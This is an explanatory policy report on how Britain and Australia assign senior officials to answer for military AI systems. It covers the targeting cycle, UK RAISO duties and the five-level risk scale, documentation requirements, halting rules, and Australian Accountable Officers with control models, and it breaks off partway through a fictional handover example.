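# Accountability Roles and Documentation Duties for Senior Officers in Charge of Military AI

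## What it means to answer for a military AI system

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sift intelligence, plan operations, manage supplies, and help find and choose targets. Defence ministries have begun to name senior people who must answer for these systems, and to specify what they must approve, record and review. Britain requires each of its main defence organisations to appoint a senior officer for AI. Australia names an official who answers for a system at the current stage of its life cycle. The United States requires top officials to approve certain autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. The British and Australian rules cover systems ranging from personnel software to weapons. The hardest cases involve targeting, where a program can influence a decision to kill without formally making it.

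### Basic terms

Being *accountable* for something means having to explain how it turned out and bear the consequences. Being *responsible* means having the job of doing it, or of making sure someone does. *Responsibility vs Accountability, what is the difference?*, part of a training tool made with the British defence laboratory Dstl, makes a similar distinction, in which several people can share responsibility but accountability typically rests with one. It also cautions about hindsight. A court martial already knows the outcome, so to judge fairly, it has to consider what the person knew, or should have known, at the time.

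Accountability cannot pass to a machine. The Australian Department of Defence says so explicitly in *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2025), and adds that officials who delegate a task stay accountable for it. Some writers, such as Assaad and Hepworth (2025) in *A systems engineering lifecycle approach to responsible AI*, include accountability in the meaning of responsibility, so it helps to check which duty a text describes as well as which word it uses.

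An *owner* is the senior person a directive names to answer for an AI system, or for AI across an organisation. Official titles vary by country. A *risk owner* formally accepts a particular risk and must then manage it. This is usually the residual risk, the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place and working. *Assurance* is evidence, arranged into an argument, that people can rely on a system for a stated use.

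Another item from the training tool, *AI-Driven Command Decisions and Battlefield Recommendations*, describes a case in which these do not coincide. A headquarters wants software that recommends actions based on battlefield data, partly to free staff officers for other work. Under time pressure, a commander launches a strike that the software recommended. The data on civilian movements prove wrong, many civilians die, and the strike fails to achieve its military objective.

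That case can be extended to include more people. A data team had to keep the civilian-movement feed current, so the team is responsible for the feed. The risk owner is a brigadier who, before the software entered service, signed a paper accepting that the feed sometimes runs six hours late, on condition that operators check it against drone video. The owner is a general who answers for all AI in the organisation and had to make sure that somebody held each of these jobs, but who may never have heard of this target. The assurance is a file of test results that supports using the software to plan a day ahead, and nobody had extended it to strikes at ten minutes' notice. The commander is accountable for the strike. The original case divides the burden similarly, with developers answering for the system's accuracy, the military organisation for training and guidelines, and commanders "ultimately"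 for their own actions.

### The targeting cycle, and where AI enters it

Targeting is the step-by-step process of finding, checking, approving, attacking and assessing a target. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) divides it into six phases. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025), a study from the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, condenses these phases to show where AI is used.

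The targeting cycle begins with the commander's intent. Allied governments approve broad sets of targets, and the commander's staff turn them into objectives and guidance. An annex to the operation plan records who holds target engagement authority, the power to approve an attack. Blanchard and Bruun think AI support at this stage is still mostly an aspiration, although wargaming software may have some indirect influence.

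Target development comes next, and AI already does a good deal of it. Analysts study how an adversary's forces work, pick out the parts that matter and build a file on each possible target. Software can sort the sensor data, flag objects in it and nominate people as targets, for instance when their daily movements correlate with those of suspected targets. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) treats processing intelligence and nominating targets as separate uses, each with its own difficulties. Operations staff then validate each target by checking that it fits the commander's objectives, the law and the rules of engagement, and that the sources are credible. Validated targets go onto a target list. Protected sites, such as those covered by international law, go onto a no-strike list. A validation board can reject a bad nomination but is less likely to notice something the software never flagged.

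In the third phase, capabilities analysis, staff match targets to weapons or other means and estimate the harm to civilians. Software can propose the weapon. Blanchard and Bruun cite an American start-up that advertised a chatbot, supposedly trained on military doctrine and the law of war, to help choose a munition. AI can also help protect civilians. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* describes a Palantir application, used by the US Air Force, that can scan unstructured data for signs of civilians at risk.

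The staff then submit a ranked list of targets to the commander, whose approval makes it a formal order to engage. Software that ranks targets affects this decision before the approval, by setting which targets the commander sees first. In the fifth phase, units plan their missions and attack. AI can track a target that people have already chosen. An Israeli system called "Where's Daddy?" reportedly used phone location data to alert operators when a chosen person reached a given place. In the last phase, assessment, staff judge the damage, with AI help if they have it, and track civilian casualties.

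NATO calls this deliberate targeting when there is time for all of it. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that turn up during current operations, usually within a 24-hour period, and the same checks have to fit into far less time. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*, from the London defence institute RUSI, cites reports of nearly 900 strikes in the first 12 hours of the American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026, or more than one a minute. It also describes a European general who wants to identify 3,000 targets a day. Forces can prepare targets long before a war, as Israel does with its target "banks", so such a pace does not prove that people skipped the checks. But files prepared in advance go out of date, and AI-enabled databases now do some of the updating.

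### Autonomous weapons and decision support

Once someone activates it, an autonomous weapon can identify, select and attack targets without further human action. It need not contain AI, and some classifications include landmines. An AI decision-support system sorts data, flags objects or recommends options, and leaves the formal decision to a person. According to Blanchard and Bruun, people choose the type of target for an autonomous weapon in advance and the weapon applies that general choice to a particular object, whereas the user of a decision-support system chooses the particular target.

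Mistakes therefore cause harm differently in the two kinds of system. An autonomous weapon that mistakes a civilian for a combatant will attack unless something stops it, whereas a decision-support system that makes the same error harms nobody until a person believes its output and acts on it. That person can be a safeguard, but only if they are able and willing to disagree. Blanchard and Bruun warn that automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output over one's own reasoning, can leave the human as a passive approver. *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), the UK Ministry of Defence's main directive on AI, notes that errors in digital systems generally can be subtle, and that a credible wrong answer may mislead an operator.

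Whether a weapon counts as autonomous can also depend on its setting and the orders in force. The American Patriot air-defence missile has a manual mode, in which an operator decides whether to fire at the target the system has selected, and an "auto-fire" mode, in which the system engages by itself. A rule that applies only to autonomous weapons has to account for equipment that can switch between modes, and it leaves out most of the software in the targeting cycle.

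### The older layers of answerability

New owners join a structure in which many people are already accountable. The commander who orders a strike answers for it directly, and a commander who holds engagement authority may delegate it only where the rules permit. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), published by DKI APCSS, an American defence institute in Hawaii, stresses that humanitarian law requires commanders to foresee, within reason, what their weapons will do, but does not require the weapons to have intentions.

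Under the doctrine of *command responsibility*, commanders can also be criminally liable for war crimes committed by people under their effective control, if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The statute of the International Criminal Court contains a version of this rule. The rule applies only if a subordinate committed a crime, and an honest mistake is generally not one. *The AI Ethics Principle of Responsibility and LOAC*, from the Lieber Institute, the law-of-war centre at West Point, describes a hypothetical human crew and an AI component that each mistake a school for an enemy command post. It considers whether the same error could be reasonable for the human and unreasonable for the machine. The answer matters for command responsibility because a commander who uses a system knowing that it makes such errors is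 in a different position from one who had no warning.

*State responsibility* means that a state answers under international law for the conduct of its armed forces and owes reparation when that conduct breaks the law, even if no individual is found guilty. A government cannot escape this responsibility by blaming a contractor's software that its own troops used. On paper, this may be the most dependable layer of accountability for victims, but it does not identify anyone inside the ministry who should have acted differently.

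Legal review comes earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states that have joined the Protocol to determine whether the use of any new weapon, means or method of warfare "would, in some or all circumstances, be prohibited", as quoted in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022). Britain and Australia are bound by the article; the United States has not ratified the Protocol and reviews weapons under its own policy. Under the Australian rules, staff are to seek legal advice on AI in a weapon system at the earliest opportunity and establish at which stages a review is necessary. A rule about weapons applies less clearly to a program that only ranks targets, even when the program has more influence on who dies than the choice of missile does.

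Finally, an official answers for delivering the equipment. In Britain this is the Senior Responsible Owner, who is responsible for delivering one programme or project. The job is to get a working capability into service, and the people who later operate it belong to another chain. People in all these roles work within ordinary procedures. *The Tactical Governance of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (Persi Paoli and Afina, 2025) lists procurement rules, doctrine, standard operating procedures, logbooks and after-action reviews, and argues that armed forces could use these existing tools to govern AI.

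### Why ministries wanted more

In its 2024 directive, Britain left the established roles for governing software unchanged and called for additional governance of AI, citing public concern about its use in lethal systems and in systems that directly affect people. The new roles were not meant to fill a gap in the law, since Britain's submission to the UN Secretary-General, which *What is meant by “an accountability gap”?* quotes, denies any gap in how humanitarian law applies to autonomy in weapons. Yet in its 2022 statement, the ministry had listed a possible "responsibility gap" between AI systems and the commanders responsible for them among the main challenges of adoption. These positions are compatible because a law can apply to everyone involved even when it is very hard to work out who did which part.

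The number of contributors is one cause of that difficulty. A system may combine AI and ordinary software from several suppliers, with data that someone else collected and labelled. The UK Ministry of Defence therefore refuses to treat the operator as solely responsible for how a system behaves. It wants a named person to be responsible for each contributing factor, including the correctness of the training data. The British training tool gives the example of someone who minds a neighbour's dog. That person answers for what the dog does, but the neighbour shares the responsibility if they kept quiet about its dislike of postmen. Similarly, a development team that hands a system over to a military unit may know of a weakness that the unit does not.

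Opaque outputs make it even harder to answer for a system. The ministry accepts that explaining an individual machine-learning decision in human terms can be difficult or impossible, so it relies on heavy testing to let people judge the overall risk of using the system. That is reasonable for an approval decision, but it helps much less after a bad strike, when an investigator wants to know why the software flagged a particular house. DKI APCSS makes the fair point that human decisions under stress have always been opaque too, and that software can at least record which information it processed.

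An approval can also become outdated. A legal review or programme milestone records a judgement made on one date, and some AI systems keep adapting after it. Even a system that does not learn in service may need retraining, and the UK Ministry of Defence requires tests of old as well as new behaviour after an update, because a model can lose abilities it previously had. A detector that works on one kind of terrain or vehicle may also do badly if the enemy switches to another. Somebody therefore needs to answer for the system after the reviewers have signed and the programme team has left.

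### Main documents, 2012 to 2026

Persi Paoli and Afina trace the American principles and NATO's strategy, and Blanchard and Bruun date the later international texts.

- **November 2012:** The United States issues Directive 3000.09 on autonomy in weapon systems.
- **February 2020:** The US Department of Defense adopts five ethical principles for AI.
- **October 2021:** NATO adopts an AI strategy with principles of responsible use.
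- **June 2022:** Britain publishes *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* alongside its Defence AI Strategy.
- **January 2023:** The United States updates Directive 3000.09.
- **February 2023:** The first summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM) produces a Call to Action.
- **November 2023:** The United States publishes the Political Declaration on military AI and autonomy.
- **July 2024:** NATO revises its AI strategy.
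- **September 2024:** The second REAIM summit produces a Blueprint for Action.
- **November 2024:** Britain issues version 1.1 of its directive on dependable AI, JSP 936 Part 1.
- **December 2024:** The UN General Assembly adopts resolution 79/239 on military AI.
- **2025:** The UK Ministry of Defence reports on the work of its Responsible AI Senior Officers.
- **March 2026:** Australia publishes its policy settings, which carry a 2025 copyright date.

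## Britain's senior officer for each defence organisation

JSP 936 Part 1, Britain's November 2024 directive on dependable AI, requires each main defence organisation to appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). Joint Service Publications (JSPs) apply across the armed services and the ministry's civilian bodies. Because the role is attached to an organisation, one officer may cover both a drone's object detector and the software that helps with personnel work. Project leaders and risk owners keep their existing duties, and the RAISO must make sure the arrangements around them work.

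### "Must" and "should"

The UK Ministry of Defence uses "must" for compulsory actions and "should" for good practice, which staff are to consider and apply as far as they can. Both words often appear in the same paragraph. For example, staff must label any document or image they make with the help of AI, and if the product carries a high risk, they should also give whoever owns the risk of acting on it information about how the AI was developed and tested.

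Even requirements worded with "must" allow some leeway. In a cover note, the ministry describes the directive as in many respects an "aiming point or ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools are unfinished. Organisations that cannot yet comply should understand the risk and plan how to comply. If the nature of a particular AI system makes a requirement impossible to meet, the team may tailor the requirement but must then assess and manage the extra risk.

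The directive covers most of the AI in the targeting cycle, including software that detects objects in surveillance imagery and tools that help staff develop courses of action. It leaves out search engines, predictive text and common office tools whose output carries little risk. In November 2026, *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026) reported the results of a Freedom of Information request. The ministry does not centrally track this use, and it leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. Neither fact proves a breach, since the labelling rule does not require a central register and much of this writing may involve exempt office tools. But without central tracking, it is hard to see how senior officials could tell whether staff follow the rule.

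### What a RAISO has to do

The head of each organisation must ensure that the RAISO is competent and has adequate resources, but the directive leaves the choice of person open. The Ministry of Defence's *AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* for September 2024, from a meeting of its outside advisers on AI ethics, record that 18 organisations had appointed a RAISO by then. A year later, *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), the ministry's report on the RAISOs' work, listed 17 organisations. They include the Army and the Royal Air Force, but also the UK Hydrographic Office and the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. No detailed job description would suit all of these organisations, and the ministry did not write one. Instead, each RAISO must set up whatever supporting roles the organisation needs, with clearly defined responsibilities and competencies.

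The RAISO's main duty is to ensure that "appropriate assurance" is in place for every AI project within their area of accountability. To do that, the RAISO has to know which projects exist, so every project that develops or uses AI must identify its RAISO, and the Senior Responsible Owner (SRO) of a medium- or high-risk project must inform the RAISO about it. RAISOs must also have a way to capture risks from the remaining projects.

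This arrangement has two weaknesses. "Medium" and "high" do not appear in the directive's five-level risk scale, so an SRO has to guess whether a "moderate" project counts. The duty to inform the RAISO also depends on the project's own risk rating. An SRO who underrates a project has no specific duty to report it, and the RAISO then has to rely on the general mechanism to catch the mistake.

The RAISO must ensure that the risks of trade-offs between ethical concerns and military effect are identified and managed. For example, lowering a detector's confidence threshold helps it find more camouflaged launchers but also makes it mistake more tractors for launchers. Part 1 does not require the RAISO to choose the threshold, and gives the RAISO no explicit power to overrule whoever does. *The UK's AI Principles*, a card in the training tool made with Dstl, describes a more active officer, who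 personally evaluates what the military requirements imply.

The directive is more demanding when AI moves between organisations, for example from the equipment-buying agency to the Army. The transferring RAISO must ensure that the receiving organisation has proper accountability mechanisms, and the receiving RAISO must "understand and accept the risk of using the product". These requirements should help reveal any weakness that only the developers know about. On a plain reading, the receiving RAISO could veto the transfer by refusing to accept the risk, but the directive does not specify what happens after a refusal. This question will come up more often, because the Ministry of Defence expects transfers from research and acquisition teams to operational organisations to increase.

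Other safeguards inside a project are only recommended. Large projects, and those with significant ethical risk, should have at least an Ethics Manager and some independent check on ethics. The manager may also have another job, such as safety or quality manager, if they are competent and independent enough.

Once a year, the executive board of each organisation must send a Statement of AI Ethical Assurance, supported by auditable evidence, to the Second Permanent Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants. The ministry's 2025 report describes the RAISO as the person who submits it. These accounts can both be true if the RAISO prepares the statement and the board issues it, but it matters who formally makes the declaration, because a board that only forwards a RAISO's paper could later blame the RAISO for its contents. The first statements all reported a shortage of qualified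 staff, so understaffed teams probably produced some of the evidence behind them.

### Five levels of risk

The UK Ministry of Defence requires a risk rating for each use of AI. The rating combines the likelihood of harm with its impact and determines who must approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical | The Second Permanent Secretary or, by exception, ministers |
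| Severe | The Second Permanent Secretary or, by exception, ministers |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the Joint Requirements Oversight Committee or the Investments Approvals Committee |
| Moderate | The organisation itself, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |
| Minor | The organisation itself, which may delegate to its ordinary business processes |

The RAISO does not appear in the table. An organisation could give its RAISO a part in approving moderate and minor risks, but Part 1 does not require it to.

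One strength of the system is that ethical risk alone can send a project to a higher level. The ministry normally refers projects upwards because of financial risk or their effect on defence outputs, and a cheap piece of software might never reach those thresholds. Under the directive, it may still have to go to a defence-wide committee or even to ministers. Each rating applies to a particular use, so a team that wants to use an approved tool for a different job has to rate the new use. Any change that alters the overall risk also requires a new ethical risk assessment.

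Dstl designed a toolkit for these assessments, and the Ministry of Defence presented it to its advisers in September 2024. According to *The UK's AI Principles*, a team begins by answering five questions: what it wants to achieve, why it is using AI, who might be affected, where the system will operate and how it might fail. The last question also covers deliberate misuse and the likely effect of not using the system. If the risk is rated medium or higher, the team should bring in specialists and other affected people. High and very high risks need more senior approval, with support from ethics experts.

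Under existing policy, two kinds of AI merit "special attention" whatever their cost: AI used in kinetic effects, meaning physical force such as shelling or bombing, and AI used in novel and contentious applications. Such projects go to the Defence AI and Autonomy Unit, the ministry's AI policy team, but the wording leaves unclear whether this requirement covers all of them or only those risky enough to need approval from the top of the department. The training card supports the wider reading. Under either reading, referral to the unit is different from approval.

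### A vehicle-flagging tool

Suppose an artillery headquarters wants software that looks for enemy vehicles in drone video. The software marks each possible vehicle and sends its position to the staff who prepare targets. People still validate the targets, and a commander approves any attack. All the numbers and rating cut-offs in this example are invented.

The tool flags 400 vehicles a day, of which 20 are civilian. Without safeguards, the targeting staff would receive all 20 as possible enemy vehicles. The mistake could kill people and would happen every day, so the team rates this initial risk Critical. If the ministry based approvals on initial risk, the project would go to the Second Permanent Secretary.

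The team then adds two safeguards. An analyst compares each flag with a second source, and in trials the analysts reject 19 of every 20 civilian vehicles. With this check alone, they would wrongly accept one civilian vehicle a day, and the team would rate the risk Major. The team also restricts the tool to an area that most civilians have left, which cuts the number of civilian vehicles it flags from 20 a day to two. With both safeguards, the analysts wrongly accept one about every ten days. The team now rates the risk Moderate, and the Army can approve the tool itself.

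The directive allows this. The UK Ministry of Defence bases approval on residual risk, assuming the safeguards are "working as intended". Almost everything an artillery headquarters does could kill people if it had no safeguards, so basing approval on initial risk would send a great many projects to the same few officials and leave them less time for each. The rule also rewards teams for adding safeguards, since a safer design gets a quicker approval.

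But the low rating is valid only while its assumptions hold. Suppose civilians return to the area, the tool again flags 20 of their vehicles a day, and tired analysts reject only half. Ten a day would then reach the targeting staff, 100 times the rate the Army approved, even though the tool had not changed. If the team had rated the project for these conditions, it would have gone to a much more senior official.

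Teams also have an incentive to overrate their own safeguards, because a lower rating means they avoid a committee. Other parts of the directive reduce this risk by requiring the team to monitor the tool's performance and operating environment, and to manage risk throughout the tool's life. The directive gives less support to the analyst's check, because it only recommends extra expert checks on outputs that support risky decisions. An approver could ask to see the initial rating next to the residual one, with evidence that each safeguard works under pressure, but Part 1 does not require the team to provide that comparison.

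It is also unclear whether the tool needs special attention. It doesn't fire anything, and the directive elsewhere treats object detection as surveillance software, but the tool's only purpose is to find targets for artillery. If the team calls it surveillance and rates it Moderate, it could enter service without anyone outside the Army considering it.

All of this would be harder if the headquarters were already at war and wanted the tool within weeks. According to the training card, urgent requirements may need a different approach to handling and owning risk. When the advisory panel discussed the problem in May 2024, participants thought it questionable to trade robustness and reliability for speed, according to the Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel Minutes* (2024). They also noted that shorter testing makes it harder to measure how predictable a system is. In the example,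 the Moderate rating depends on the figure of 19 in 20, which would be less reliable after a shorter trial.

### The files a project must keep

The approval should rest on a body of evidence. The requirements are in the directive's later chapters, on development, testing, suppliers and assurance, and the table lists the main ones.

| Subject | Compulsory | Recommended |
|---|---|---|
| Risk | An ethical risk assessment at the start and after material changes; evidence of senior leaders' risk decisions | The reason for choosing AI over existing technology, if the risk is major or higher |
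| People | An account, for each agreed use, of how humans are involved and who is accountable | An analysis of the skills that each AI role needs |
| Data | A record of where the data came from; version control; separate data for training, testing and verification | Verification data from a separate collection, where possible |
| Model | Information that lets others use or adapt the model with an understanding of its risks | Assumptions, dependencies, known errors and weaknesses |
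| Testing | Results across the intended operating conditions, including edge cases; proof of safe behaviour outside them | Evidence that the testing was sufficient |
| Service | A definition of the approved operating conditions; monitoring of performance and surroundings | Expert checks on outputs that support risky decisions |
| Suppliers | Proof of competence; arguments for trusting any third-party components | Contract terms on access to data, algorithms and models |

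For the vehicle-flagging tool, the file would show which kinds of vehicle and terrain the developers tested it on. If they tested it only on summer images of open farmland, a headquarters that wanted to use it in a snow-covered town would know that its performance there was unproven. Before anyone reuses or retrains an existing model, the risk owner must be satisfied that they have enough information to understand the risk. These files describe the system in general, so they may do little to explain a particular strike.

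The UK Ministry of Defence also must not adopt an AI system if the "assurance risk" is too great. This is the possibility that the checking process itself is unreliable, perhaps because the requirements are vague or the software is too complex to trace. The rule could stop a project that has passed every available test, but the directive sets no threshold for "too great". CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from a Washington research institute, recommends that the ministry publish minimum standards of evidence for each risk level.

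Suppliers hold much of what goes into these files. The project must document the origin of all the data used to train and test the AI, but the directive only recommends that contracts cover access to that data, so a team could be required to keep a record it has no right to obtain. CSIS points out that the ministry's standard contract terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents, not for training data or model weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves. Faster buying adds to the difficulty. Since April 2026, AI and other software have gone through a three-month fast lane, whereas large contracts used to take an average of six and a half years to award.

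The ministry has produced more practical help since 2024. Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's guide for suppliers, describes a handbook from the Defence AI Centre with templates for "model cards" and "system cards". A model card is a short, regularly updated document on a model's purpose, performance, risks and limitations. A system card covers the wider system in which the model operates. The handbook also covers how development teams should pass problems up to SROs and RAISOs. Its section on law, ethics and governance was unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

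Templates cannot determine how much evidence is enough. Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow reviewed the requirements of Part 1 and identified eight areas of practical difficulty, including the adequacy of evidence and argument. According to PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive*, they concluded that the directive provides a foundation but needs better methods, guidance and organisational capabilities. In September 2024, the advisory panel's discussion of the risk toolkit raised the question of whether the whole team or one individual should keep the log of ethical risks up to date. If everyone on a busy team shares that job, the log may well fall out of date.

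### Stopping an unsafe system

The strongest rule in the UK Ministry of Defence's directive requires a safe halt to development or deployment if significant harm is imminent, severe harm is occurring or there is a catastrophic risk. The halt must last until people can manage the risk. A system in operation that behaves outside acceptable bounds must come out of use until it has been reviewed "at the appropriate level". The rule does not specify who orders the halt.

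Suppose the harvest begins and the vehicle-flagging tool starts to mistake combine harvesters for missile launchers. An analyst can disregard the flags. The headquarters commander can use ordinary command authority to stop using the tool, but has no authority over the four other headquarters running the same model. The SRO could perhaps withdraw the tool everywhere, if the project is still running. The risk owner could withdraw their acceptance of the risk. The RAISO is well placed to see the problem across the Army, but the ministry's 2025 report excludes operational deployment from the role.

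Leaving the rule open makes some sense. A payroll program can stop overnight with little danger, but suddenly losing a targeting tool during a battle might put the unit's own soldiers at risk. The people closest to the system are likely to notice trouble first, and reserving the decision for a senior official could delay them. But if several people might have the power to stop a system, each may wait for another to act. A clearer rule could let any commander stop a system locally, name one official who can stop it everywhere, and require someone else to approve the restart.

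The Ministry of Defence already has Responsible AI Officers at working level, who can report incidents and pass concerns up to the RAISO, and it reports good early experience with them. CSIS wants contracts to specify which signs of trouble should prompt a decision about retraining a model, and who makes that decision. It would give routine retraining decisions to the RAISO, which would involve RAISOs much more closely in running individual systems than the ministry now intends.

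### The case for a limited role

In its 2025 report, the Ministry of Defence calls the RAISO's role "strategic and facilitative, not operational or technical". It also lists what RAISOs do not do:

- They are not responsible for technical delivery, for the assurance of individual systems or for the direct operational deployment of AI.
- They do not develop, test or certify AI systems.
- They do not control every part of their organisation, and they can delegate some of their responsibilities to experts.

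The ministry argues that if AI is going to be in nearly everything, organisations will have to manage it much as they manage other technology, through people who already know the equipment and its uses. Most risks therefore stay at local level, and SROs pass the more significant ones upwards. The ministry thinks that managing risks at the lowest appropriate level strikes the right balance between speed and safeguards. The RAISO's role is to make sure that the organisation has suitable processes, training and ways to raise a concern.

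There are more reasons to keep a RAISO out of technical decisions than the ministry gives. A general who had to certify every detector would either delay the work or sign whatever the engineers submitted. Someone who has certified a system also has a reason to defend it later. A RAISO who stays out of these decisions is freer to ask whether the people making them are doing it properly.

A RAISO therefore answers for different failures than an engineer or commander does. If the vehicle-flagging tool entered service untested because the Army had no process for testing AI, the RAISO would have failed. If the Army had a sound process and an engineer misread the results, the RAISO would not be mainly at fault. The handover rule complicates this division, since it requires the receiving RAISO to accept the risk of a particular product. RAISOs can take expert advice on that risk, but after accepting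 it they could hardly claim to have been responsible only for the process.

The May 2024 minutes call the job the "AI Ethics Senior Accountable Officer", when the directive had been released only inside the ministry. By September the title was Responsible AI Senior Officer (RAISO). There is little evidence that dropping the word "accountable" was a demotion. The Ministry of Defence was already describing the job in May as embedding the right culture, and neither set of minutes gives a reason for the new name. The final directive still refers to the RAISO's accountability, and according to Whittaker the later handbook makes RAISOs accountable for carrying out AI ethics and compliance work in their organisations.

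### The directive since 2024

The ministry committed to reviewing JSP 936 at least every two years, so a review of the November 2024 version was due by November 2026. No newer version of Part 1 appears to be public, and CSIS still treated the 2024 version as the current directive in 2026. The ministry may have reviewed the text without changing it, or may be revising it internally.

Part 2, which contains the guidance, exists but is not public. The UK Ministry of Defence originally planned to develop it during 2024. The training tool refers to several of its appendices, including the five opening questions and a method for identifying who might be affected. Another card from the tool, the undated *Supporting Resources*, states that the public cannot currently obtain Part 2. This is not unusual, since the ministry's *Joint Service Publication (JSP)* page notes that it does not publish all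 JSPs on the government website.

The missing Part 2 matters here, though, because the ministry said in Part 1 that it would give more detail on the RAISO's responsibilities and how they are delegated. Outsiders cannot see it, so they cannot check whether it gives someone the power to halt a system or gives a RAISO the right to refuse a handover. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, lists secrecy among the reasons for concern about human control of British military AI. The ministry may have good reasons to withhold examples of particular systems, but it is harder to think of one for withholding a description of a senior official's duties.

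In June 2026 the ministry's leaders wrote to all defence staff about adopting AI faster than Britain's adversaries. Their letter, *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (Ministry of Defence, 2026), promises a new strategic approach and work on a "legal and ethical framework for the use of AI", and announces a taskforce to speed up AI for intelligence, planning and swarms of uncrewed systems. It mentions neither JSP 936 nor the RAISOs, so it is unclear whether the new framework will build on them or replace them. A new government has since taken office. *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Cole and Wilkinson, 2026) reported in October that the new government had strengthened its commitment to its AI ambitions.

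The ministry is also going through a reorganisation known as Defence Reform, which may have changed who receives the yearly statements. Part 1 assigns them to the Second Permanent Secretary, who also approves severe and critical risks and chaired the ethics advisory panel in 2024. The Second Permanent Secretary was not among the five signatories of the June letter, who were the Defence Secretary, the Chief of the Defence Staff, the National Armaments Director, the Permanent Secretary and the Chief of Defence Nuclear. This does not prove that the post has gone or that its duties have moved. If either has happened, the ministry has not said publicly who now reads the statements or who would approve a targeting tool with a Critical rating.

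## Australia's named official for each stage of a system's life

Unlike a British RAISO, who answers for AI across a whole organisation, an Australian Accountable Officer answers for one AI capability and hands it to another official when it moves to the next stage of its life. The Australian Department of Defence set out this role in the policy settings it published in March 2026. The settings cover every kind of AI, from early research to disposal, in the department, the Australian Defence Force (ADF) and the Australian Submarine Agency. The Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence and cyber security agency, follows its own ethical framework.

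### The post and its duties

The Australian Department of Defence requires "an identifiable Defence official" to be accountable for the actions, outcomes and decisions of AI-enabled functions. This need not be a new job. The department's examples are capability managers, capability sponsors and design authorities, who already have senior roles in equipping the forces. The Accountable Officer must:

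- record and accept the system's risks, limits and controls, and communicate them before handing over to the next Accountable Officer;
- choose a suitable *control model*, which describes how people and the system work together;
- make sure that users have training and support in proportion to the risk;
- monitor, address and report on how people detect and correct unintended bias and harm.

Every transfer of the post and every delegation through the chain of command needs a record. An officer who delegates remains accountable, and officials who worked on the system earlier still answer for their decisions and contributions.

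The settings have no equivalent of Britain's five risk levels. An Accountable Officer must accept the risks, but the settings do not specify when the decision should go to someone more senior, although other defence rules may do so. The settings are also less explicit than the British handover rule about the person receiving the system. Since every Accountable Officer must accept the risks, the new one presumably must too, but it is unclear whether this has to happen before the transfer or what happens if the officer refuses.

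Defence's own scientists had asked for an accountability framework four years earlier. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022), in *Case Study*, examined an imagined command system and listed questions that such a framework should settle. The 2026 settings resolve some of them by making an official accountable even for decisions that a system makes by itself, and by making engineers and designers who work for Defence accountable for their part. But the settings do not specify which decisions a machine may make alone, or how much a commander must know about the origin of a recommendation before the commander can fairly be held accountable for approving it.

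### Control models

The department gives several examples of control models without defining each one. In common usage, they mean roughly the following:

- **Human in the loop:** the system waits for a person to approve an action.
- **Human on the loop:** the system acts by itself while a person watches and can intervene.
- **Human-machine teaming:** people and software divide the work and may pass tasks back and forth.
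- **Machine-machine teaming:** systems coordinate with each other, as when several drones divide up an area to search.

A single system can use several of these at once. Gaetjens and colleagues based their study on Allied IMPACT (AIM), a research system that Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States built to let one person direct many uncrewed vehicles. In a 2018 exercise, one operator managed 17 of them, although a single vehicle usually needs a team of about four. The operator calls a "play", such as searching an area, and AIM proposes a vehicle and a plan for the operator to approve. To release a weapon, the operator must complete nine steps. But AIM monitors plans and sends idle vehicles on patrol without the operator's approval.

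Gaetjens and colleagues imagined a later version that would detect strain in the operator's voice and eye movements. It might then hold back less urgent information or take over more tasks, which would give the operator less direct control at the busiest moments. An Accountable Officer who described the whole system as "human in the loop" would miss this loss of control, so a useful description has to cover each function separately.

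An operator may also approve an action without having had much choice. If AIM offers only a few plays, the operator may see a better course of action but have no way to order it, and Gaetjens and colleagues question whether that operator should answer for the result. In *Safety, Legal and Ethical Implications of Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a special issue of the Australian Army's journal, Assaad, Dorsey and Renic make the more general point that AI can change which options people see, how it presents them and how long people have to choose.

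Cyber Daily's *ADF outlines its AI responsibilities as it weighs up benefits* (2026) reported that the ADF plans to leave the final button press to people. The settings describe human judgement as central to lawful use, but they do not require a person to approve each action. They let the Accountable Officer choose the control model.

### One system, three handovers

Suppose Defence turns a system like AIM into equipment for finding and attacking enemy vehicles. The post-holders and test results in this example are fictional. The settings require a record of risks, limits, controls and the control model but provide no template, so the record's more detailed contents are suggestions.

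**From research to acquisition.** A design authority is the Accountable Officer while scientists build the prototype. In trials, one operator copes well with eight drones but misses alerts with twelve. The design authority should record the limit of eight, the terrain and weather during the trials, and what nobody could test. In AIM's case, Gaetjens and colleagues found that even close allies lacked a clear view of the underlying components, which made exhaustive testing extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. A capability sponsor then becomes the Accountable Officer and signs to accept these risks.

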